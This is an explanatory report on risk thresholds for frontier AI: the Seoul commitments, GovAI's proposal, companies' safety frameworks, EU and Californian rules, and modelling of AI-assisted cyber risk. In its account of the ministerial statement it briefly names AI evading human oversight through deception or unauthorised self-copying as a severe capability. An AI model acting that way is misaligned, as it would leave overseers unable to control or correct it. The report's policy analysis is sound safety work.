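# Risk thresholds for frontier AI: GovAI's proposal and the dispute over societal harms

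## The Seoul commitments and three kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, set in advance and stated in terms of a harm's likelihood and severity. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have used such limits since at least the 1980s. The idea is recent in artificial intelligence, where the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A small number of companies build these systems, and whenever one of them starts a large training run or releases a model, it accepts some risk on behalf of everyone else.

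### What companies and governments promised

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. The commitments are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company tests frontier models and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

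The wording on thresholds is fairly demanding. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, companies would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They would check whether a model had breached a threshold and how close it was to doing so. They would also explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep risk below the thresholds.

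The companies did not specify what a threshold should measure. Under a closing definition, they can base thresholds on what a model can do, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which the model is used or other relevant factors, but "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company could therefore keep the promise by listing dangerous abilities, without stating a probability of harm. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

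Four more companies joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union made a parallel promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the level of risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They gave two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks. A model might help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. China took part in the summit but did not sign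 the statement.

People sometimes choose to accept a severe risk, so setting a threshold for intolerable risk requires a further judgement about what is acceptable. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would work together on where risks become severe. On that reading, the judgement about what is acceptable stayed with the companies.

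### Compute, capability and risk

A month after the summit, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), proposed how companies and regulators might fill in what the commitments had left open. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation whose director, Ben Garfinkel, had called the commitments "a crucial and historic step forward".

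Koessler and colleagues define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Some risk managers also use the word for good outcomes, but here benefits come in only later, as a reason for accepting more or less risk. The paper covers harm to individuals, groups and society, mainly through threats to public safety and security. It sets aside a company's own legal, financial and reputational risks.

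"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" distinguishes three kinds of threshold. Each is a predefined value above which extra safety measures are needed, but the three measure different things and suit different purposes.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more than that as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must then evaluate them, mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early in development, but it is only an indirect measure of risk. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter to pick out models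 that deserve a closer look, not to decide whether a company may go ahead.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Because evaluators can test for such abilities, at least roughly, GovAI proposes using capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures, up to and including a pause. But capability is only a proxy for risk. If two models are equally good at this task, but one company admits only vetted users while another lets anyone download its model, both models cross the same threshold but pose very different risks. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources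 they have, and how well society has prepared.

A risk threshold limits the risk of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They call risk thresholds the ideal measure for deciding when more safety is necessary, but also immature, because nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds.

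Writers do not always distinguish these terms. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, called its limits "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do, which makes them capability thresholds under GovAI's definitions. The British government announced the ministers' plan as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", although the ministers' examples are capabilities.

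### What the companies published

In mid-2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies that set capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues found no company that had set a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. They said Google's 2018 pledge to proceed only where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" might count as such a limit, though a very vague one.

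The Seoul deadline produced more policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that researches frontier model safety, compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published as of December 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two were borderline, since IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI.

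Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia did not. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Every signatory had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risk below its thresholds, so several of the companies that did publish frameworks had left out part of what they agreed to.

The most detailed review of these frameworks comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework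 scores 0% on a criterion it omits and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
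| G42 | 24% | 18% | below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | below 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | below 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | below 10% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | below 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | below 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | below 10% |

"Risk tolerance" in the last column is SaferAI's term for the maximum risk a company will accept, which is a risk threshold in GovAI's sense. No company stated that maximum as a probability combined with a severity, and none scored above 10% on that narrower criterion.

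Some companies specified a severity of harm but not the probability of it they would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI named more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and did not set a tolerance for losing control of a model. Two of the companies without capability thresholds came closest to using the language of risk. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and Nvidia scored risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but neither set a maximum in those terms.

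Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written down, so a firm with good unpublished practices would score badly, and one that ignored its own policy could score well. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement, that the benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A low mark for risk tolerance does not mean a company breached the Seoul commitments, which never required a probability.

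The same evaluation found that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantifying their capability thresholds. Most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. It is hard to see how an outsider could tell whether a model has breached such a threshold. No company documented a process for setting its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance about it, although they had agreed in Seoul to take input on their thresholds and explain how they chose them.

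The two highest-scoring companies have both changed their policies since. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It still lists capability thresholds, but beside each one it now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The earlier policy had committed Anthropic to reduce the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. In its place, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall level of risk from its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify it.

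That is in tension with the Seoul commitments, where the promise not to develop or deploy carried no exception for what competitors might do. But the signatories had reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic did explain. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow in practice, but it also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

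Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two capability levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. It judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. The capability threshold worked as GovAI had proposed, because a finding about what a model can do triggered a demand for stronger safeguards without requiring an agreed estimate of how probable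 an attack was. OpenAI had already said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, which the company had largely imagined in 2023.

### From promise to partial duty

On the day of the Seoul announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them. Two jurisdictions have since turned part of the commitments into law.

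The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a provider can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR reproduces, requires signatories to define "appropriate systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk, as part of deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. They must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they "may additionally incorporate model propensities, risk estimates, and/or other suitable metrics". Signatories must therefore set capability thresholds but don't have to use risk estimates. This is close to the practical advice of Koessler and colleagues, but it omits the step they regard as the foundation, which is to state a limit on risk and derive the capability levels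 from it.

California's Senate Bill 53 directly requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds. Here too the statute describes the thresholds in terms of capabilities, as a way to identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk".

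Companies have responded by publishing additional documents. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Readers now have to compare two documents to find out what limits either company has accepted.

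These requirements are binding, but only narrowly. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and a threshold worded as "meaningful uplift" will not make it clearer. Both the European measure and the Californian clause require companies to have thresholds but let them choose the level of risk.

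## Deciding what risk to limit and at what level

Before companies can set a risk limit, such as one in a million, they have to decide what it measures, over what period and compared with what. Koessler and colleagues found no guidance on these choices that they considered good, so they reviewed the limits that regulators use in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, shipping and the transport of hazardous materials, and looked for what those limits had in common.

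### Which harms count

A threshold can cover deaths, injuries or economic damage, or only harm from one cause, such as deaths from biological attacks. A narrower threshold needs a stricter limit because it covers less of the total risk. For example, ten separate limits of one in a million together allow a total risk of about ten in a million.

US rules for rocket launches limit the expected number of public casualties per launch, rather than a probability. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, used to set a limit of 30 casualties per million launches for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and the blast wave from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) merged these into a single limit of 1 casualty per 10,000 launches, roughly three times the old limit for each hazard. Under this measure,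 a 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty is as bad as a one in a million chance of a hundred casualties.

Merging the limits also changed which launches could go ahead. A rocket that scored 50 in a million for toxic release and 5 in a million for each of the other hazards would have failed under the old rule, even though its total risk is well below the old combined maximum of 90 in a million. It would pass under the new rule. The new limit is also looser than its stated value. The FAA gives it to one significant figure, so a launch can pass with a risk of up to 149 in a million, about two-thirds more than the old total. Operators can also ask for an exemption, as SpaceX did for some Starship flights, according to the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*.

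Many regulators set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill a group of people. They also have to choose the period over which to measure risk. Aviation regulators measure it per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might fit the business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a yearly limit could miss it. Risk is easier to assess over a shorter period, but the limit then needs to be stricter, as it does when it covers a narrower range of harms.

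The territory a risk threshold should cover is harder to choose for AI than for a nuclear plant. The US nuclear regulator considers the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the wider population within fifty miles. AI companies sell their services worldwide, and an attacker can use a model against a target in any country, so the territory may have to be unlimited.

The last choice of scope is what kind of causation counts. The legal "but-for" test would count any harm that would not have happened without the model, including a huge number of cases in which the model made only a small contribution. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as an example of a narrower rule, counting only harm that stems directly from developing, deploying or using a system. This rule would cover the victim of a criminal who used the system but not a worker who lost a job to it, which is a large exclusion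 for anyone worried about harms spread across society.

### Compared with what

For risks that predate AI, such as criminal hacking, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit marginal risk, meaning the increase that a model causes over a stated baseline. If a risk does not exist without AI, such as a system escaping human control, the limit applies to the total risk because there is no baseline risk to subtract.

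GovAI proposes expressing the increase in risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people. A limit of "no more than 5%" would treat the two alike.

Developers have not agreed on a baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that they compare models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or competitors' models. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model is released. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack was 1% before AI could help with it, is 1.4% with the systems now available, and would be 1.5% after a new release. The new model adds half a percentage point compared with a world without AI, but only a tenth of a point compared with existing systems. A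 limit of 0.2 points would block the release if the baseline is a world without AI, but allow it if the baseline is existing systems. If the baseline moved with each release, the limit would also allow the next model to add another tenth of a point.

A company could go further and count the systems it expects competitors to release soon. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they apply a stricter test. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a new transport system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

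### Measuring a baseline for cybercrime

Once a company has chosen a baseline, someone has to measure it. *Global Cybercrime Damages*, by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of GovAI (2026), tries to do this for cybercrime, including online fraud. It reviews 27 estimates of yearly damage, which range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. The highest came from a 2018 RAND report, which used three models and got totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The largest total would be about 22% of the world's economic output. Two of the models estimated how much attackers could destroy but ignored how likely they were to attack.

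Lukosiute and colleagues built their own estimate from three parts:

- Businesses lose about $200 billion a year. In a British government survey, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack, 16% of those had suffered a bad outcome, and the worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per business. The researchers tripled it to allow for other incidents, then scaled it up to the whole British economy and to the world.
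- Individuals also lose about $200 billion, which the researchers extrapolated from a 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults.
- Organisations spend roughly another $100 billion on defence. This is half of the world's spending on cybersecurity, on the assumption that the other half goes on responding to incidents.

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Several of the multipliers are guesses, and the researchers label them as such. One that greatly affects the result is the assumption that the six types of crime covered by the American survey make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals. Their share was 14% in 2024, according to the same report, and using that figure would raise individual losses to about $440 billion. The total would still fall inside the interval, but the $500 billion figure is only an order-of-magnitude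 estimate.

Even so, the estimate helps in choosing a limit. Against a baseline of $500 billion, AI would have to increase cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion of damage, by 2% to add $10 billion, and by 0.2% to add $1 billion, the figure that both xAI and California use. Criminals could plausibly cause a 20% increase just by carrying out their existing attacks more efficiently. At the ends of the interval, though, an extra $100 billion could mean a 100% increase in cybercrime or a 10% one.

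Whether damage crosses a limit also depends on whether the limit applies to a single event or to a year's total. WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, cost at most about $10 billion, so an attack on that scale would fall far short of a $100 billion limit on a single event. The same limit on a year's total damage would be much easier to cross.

The estimate is of little use for checking afterwards whether AI has crossed such a limit. Its confidence interval is $900 billion wide, and victims don't report most cybercrime, so nobody could see an extra $100 billion in the totals. The estimate also leaves out indirect costs such as stolen intellectual property. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore propose tracking a representative set of attacks through narrower signs, such as AI-generated code in malicious software. A standing panel of experts would then judge whether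 damage in any category of crime had risen by, say, 20%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) already uses the $500 billion baseline to calibrate a cyber threshold, along with tests of how far AI agents get through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

### Three ways to choose a level

Regulators have decided what level of risk is acceptable in three main ways. One is to look at the risks people already take, which economists call their revealed preferences. Some regulators have looked at everyday activities such as driving. But drivers choose to drive and get most of the benefit, while most people exposed to the risks of frontier AI have made no such choice. Other regulators have looked at the risks society accepts from a comparable industry. In 1983, the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity, but it is less obvious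 which industry to compare with frontier AI.

Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many now limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. British nuclear regulators use two limits. They treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

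Aviation's limit of one in a billion looks far stricter than the British nuclear limits partly because it applies per flight-hour rather than per year. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year at exactly that limit would have about a three in a million chance per year of a failure that prevented safe flight and landing. That failure could kill everyone on board, while the nuclear limits concern the death of one person. Anyone adapting a limit for AI has to account for the period and the harm it covers as well as the number.

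For accidents that kill many people at once, there is no common figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people:

| Regulator and activity | Unacceptable above, per year | Acceptable below, per year |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
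| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones. Switzerland's threshold for an unacceptable risk is a thousand times lower than one in a million, a level Britain considers acceptable. The two sets of limits cover different activities, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a company seeking a lenient limit on catastrophic AI risk and a campaigner seeking a strict one could both find a precedent.

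In the Dutch nuclear industry, the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people must not exceed 1 in 100,000 divided by N squared.

| Deaths in one accident | N | Highest acceptable probability per year | Average deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

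If the formula divided by N alone, the last column would stay the same throughout, and one accident killing 1,000 people would count as much as a hundred accidents killing ten each. Squaring N makes the limit stricter per death for larger accidents. The allowed probability follows an inverse square, so ten times as many deaths means a hundredth of the probability, although Koessler and colleagues incorrectly describe the decline as exponential. Extended to an event that killed a million people, the formula would allow a yearly probability of one in a quadrillion. Nobody can estimate AI risks anywhere near that precisely, so an AI regulator could more easily adopt the principle of stricter limits per death for larger accidents than the formula itself.

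The remaining method is a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Few regulators seem to have attempted one, with shipping as the main exception. Koessler and colleagues think it may be necessary for AI because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits.

### Benefits, costs and uncertainty

In a cost-benefit analysis, greater benefits can justify a looser limit on risk. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit society should receive for each death it risks. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue as a proxy for benefits. Revenue is a poor proxy for AI's benefits, since a fundamental scientific discovery may help many people without earning the developer much. It is also hard to say how much discrimination or disinformation a scientific advance would outweigh.

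Koessler and colleagues would decide how to account for benefits when defining the threshold. Some safety guidance tells regulators to ignore benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level, but Koessler and colleagues read this as advice on applying a threshold that already exists. The distinction is useful because a limit would not constrain a company much if the company could bring up the benefits again whenever a model exceeded it.

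Reducing risk also takes money and time. A regulator can allow for this by setting a looser limit, or by using two limits with an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") zone between them. A company can't use cost to justify a risk above the upper limit. Between the limits, it must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This gives companies a reason to keep improving after they have met the minimum. Critics consider ALARP vague, and some say it stifles innovation or makes people too cautious. The "grossly disproportionate" test would probably be even harder to apply to AI, where the benefit of a safeguard depends on a risk that nobody can estimate well.

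The estimates of harm, benefit and cost will all be uncertain, so a regulator has to choose between a strict limit that will sometimes block a safe enough model and a loose one that will sometimes allow a model that isn't. Koessler and colleagues favour a wider margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. In the US rocket rule, the FAA instead used the uncertainty in casualty estimates to justify the rounding, which let more launches through.

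Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis for frontier AI. They argue that it works poorly under high uncertainty and for public goods and harms that are hard to quantify, all of which are central here. They mention robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option against many plausible futures, but note that such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI.

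### Setting a limit without an accident record

There is little data from past AI incidents, so estimates of the risk rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement. This objection came up at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought AI developers and researchers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants pointed out that frontier systems are new, constantly changing and used for many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss limits for it.

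The reply is sound but limited. A society can decide how much risk it will accept before it can measure the risk accurately, and the US rocket rules suggest how it might adjust the limit later. The US Air Force carried out more than 5,000 launches under the old limit of 30 in a million per hazard before deciding in 2010 that it could safely allow 100 in a million for the three hazards combined. The FAA, which had based its own limits on the Air Force's, followed six years later.

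Established industries also depend on calculation for very rare events, because even long experience provides limited evidence about them. When the rocket company Orbital Sciences asked for a more "realistic" limit on the risk to individuals, the FAA refused. It reasoned that there had been at most a few thousand US launches, so a clean record was what one would expect at a risk of one in a million.

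But the comparison with nuclear power addresses only AI's novelty. A reactor has one purpose and a known location, and its designers can work through the ways it might fail, whereas a general-purpose model can contribute to harm in ways its developer never considered. That is a reason to start with a few well-defined risks and treat the first limits as provisional.

### Who should decide

No calculation can settle how many deaths are acceptable or how much weight to give to future generations. Participants in the OECD session warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally make those judgements, because they have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. An AI company gains from a release while other people bear much of the risk. Until regulators act, companies should set limits themselves.

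A UK House of Commons committee reached a similar conclusion on 18 November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first being that it does not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. Britain has no legislation on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. On 30 November, the committee's chair wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the report's principles that day.

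As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could set a national limit on the risk people in Britain should accept, but a company abroad could still expose them to a greater risk. The gap between British and Swiss limits suggests that countries would not easily agree on a common one. The committee has called for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

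## Turning a risk limit into a capability threshold and a decision

Koessler and colleagues describe two ways a company can apply a risk limit when deciding whether to train or release a model. It can use the limit directly, by estimating the model's risk and comparing the estimate with the limit, or indirectly, by working out in advance which capabilities would push risk over the limit and then testing models for them. Since the researchers mainly want limits to help set capability thresholds, they treat the direct comparison as an optional extra check.

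### Direct and indirect use

Other industries mostly use their limits directly. If the estimated risk is too high, the company adds safety measures and estimates again. The consequence of exceeding the limit can be milder than a ban. The company might have to run further tests with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

Indirect use is rarer. The US nuclear regulator provides a precedent, since it uses its safety goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new requirements. For AI, Koessler and colleagues propose three steps:

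1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the steps from a cause, such as a model's ability, to a harm. Ideally it would include every path to harm, but companies could start with a few key scenarios.
3. Find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the threshold, and the safety measures that would bring it back down. Besides the risk model, companies could use data on near misses and small-scale harms, and extrapolate from trends.

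The ability found in the third step becomes the capability threshold. When tests show that a model has reached it, the company applies the matching safety measures without having to estimate the risk again.

In 2024, companies that built risk models mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Koessler and colleagues warn that this focus can make capability thresholds too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

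### An invented example

Suppose a company will accept a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes $10 billion in damage. All the numbers here are invented. Without the company's model, attackers make four serious attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴, or 1.99%.

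| Case | Attempts per year | Chance of success per attempt | Yearly chance of an attack | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 0.5% | 1.99% | – |
| Model A | 5 | 0.5% | 2.48% | 0.49 |
| Model B | 8 | 0.75% | 5.84% | 3.86 |
| Model B, no extra attempts | 4 | 0.75% | 2.97% | 0.98 |
| Model A, higher success rate | 5 | 0.6% | 2.96% | 0.98 |

(The rises come from unrounded figures.)

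Applied directly, the limit would narrowly allow Model A and clearly block Model B. Access controls that prevented the four extra attempts would not bring Model B within the limit, because the remaining four would still be too likely to succeed.

To use the limit indirectly, the company would run the calculation backwards. If the number of attempts stayed at four, the success rate could rise from 0.5% to about 0.63% before risk reached the limit. The company would then set its capability threshold at a test result that corresponds to this rise, perhaps the model completing a simulated attack of a certain difficulty. The arithmetic is easy, but it is much harder to know which test result means real attackers would succeed 0.63% of the time.

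The verdict on Model A could also change with a small error in the estimated success rate. If the true rate with its help is 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the rise is 0.98 points, almost twice the limit. Nobody can currently estimate such a rate to within a tenth of a percentage point.

### Why GovAI stops short of a strict rule

Because estimates are this unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. In direct use, a company would weigh the estimate alongside its capability thresholds and other considerations, such as its own legal risks and whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. In indirect use, it would also draw on expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several layers of protection. It might even keep a capability threshold after finding that it allows too much risk, because the capability is very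 beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

This flexibility weakens two of their arguments for having a limit. They argue that a limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, and that it helps ensure the company acts on its estimates. If the company can dismiss an inconvenient estimate as unreliable, the limit constrains it less in both respects. Requiring the company to notify its board or a regulator when it does so would restore some of the constraint, especially if the board or regulator could block the release.

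Other advantages don't depend on a strict rule. Limits stated in deaths or dollars let a company compare biological and cyber risks and divide its safety spending accordingly, although Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates alone would allow this too. A regulator can also set a limit without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date, but it would then need enough expertise to check each company's estimates.

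### Objections and replies

The main objection is that the risk estimates are too unreliable to use. There are few past incidents to base them on, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues reply that methods can improve with practice and better data, and that companies should rely on the estimates more as the methods improve.

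A limit also gives companies a reason to choose low risk estimates. In the invented example, estimating 0.5% instead of 0.6% makes Model A acceptable, and an outsider would struggle to prove the estimate wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, require outside assessors or have different people assess different parts of the problem. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with planning, obtaining the agent, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. Each assessor would find it harder to push the overall estimate towards a desired result. But this would help less if the company chose all the assessors and combined their answers.

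People also disagree about the value judgements behind a limit. The reply is that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, so the difficulty of agreeing is a reason to start discussing them early. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to avoid the judgements by not setting a limit, but it doesn't show that people could agree on one.

### Estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

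Researchers have started to test whether useful estimates are possible. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models built in a project led by SaferAI. Their scenarios range from an amateur diverting invoice payments to a state conducting espionage.

Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The researchers first estimated these quantities for attackers who made little or no use of AI, based on threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate the chance of success, they split each attack into stages, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it, and multiplied the chances of success at each stage.

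They then used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as measures of AI systems' ability. For each of several tasks, they asked cybersecurity experts how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve it. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then gave a second set. Their estimates covered only one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware to extort small and medium-sized businesses, and even that required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

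In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI available in autumn 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was for amateur phishing. Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but the decreases may also partly reflect a flaw in the method. The experts' ranges were narrower than those in the baseline, which left out some of the most costly outcomes and lowered the average.

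The researchers compared human and simulated experts on ransomware attacks against smaller businesses. The two groups gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. On quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were often lower, by up to 70%. After the model combined these estimates, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures as with the simulated experts' figures.

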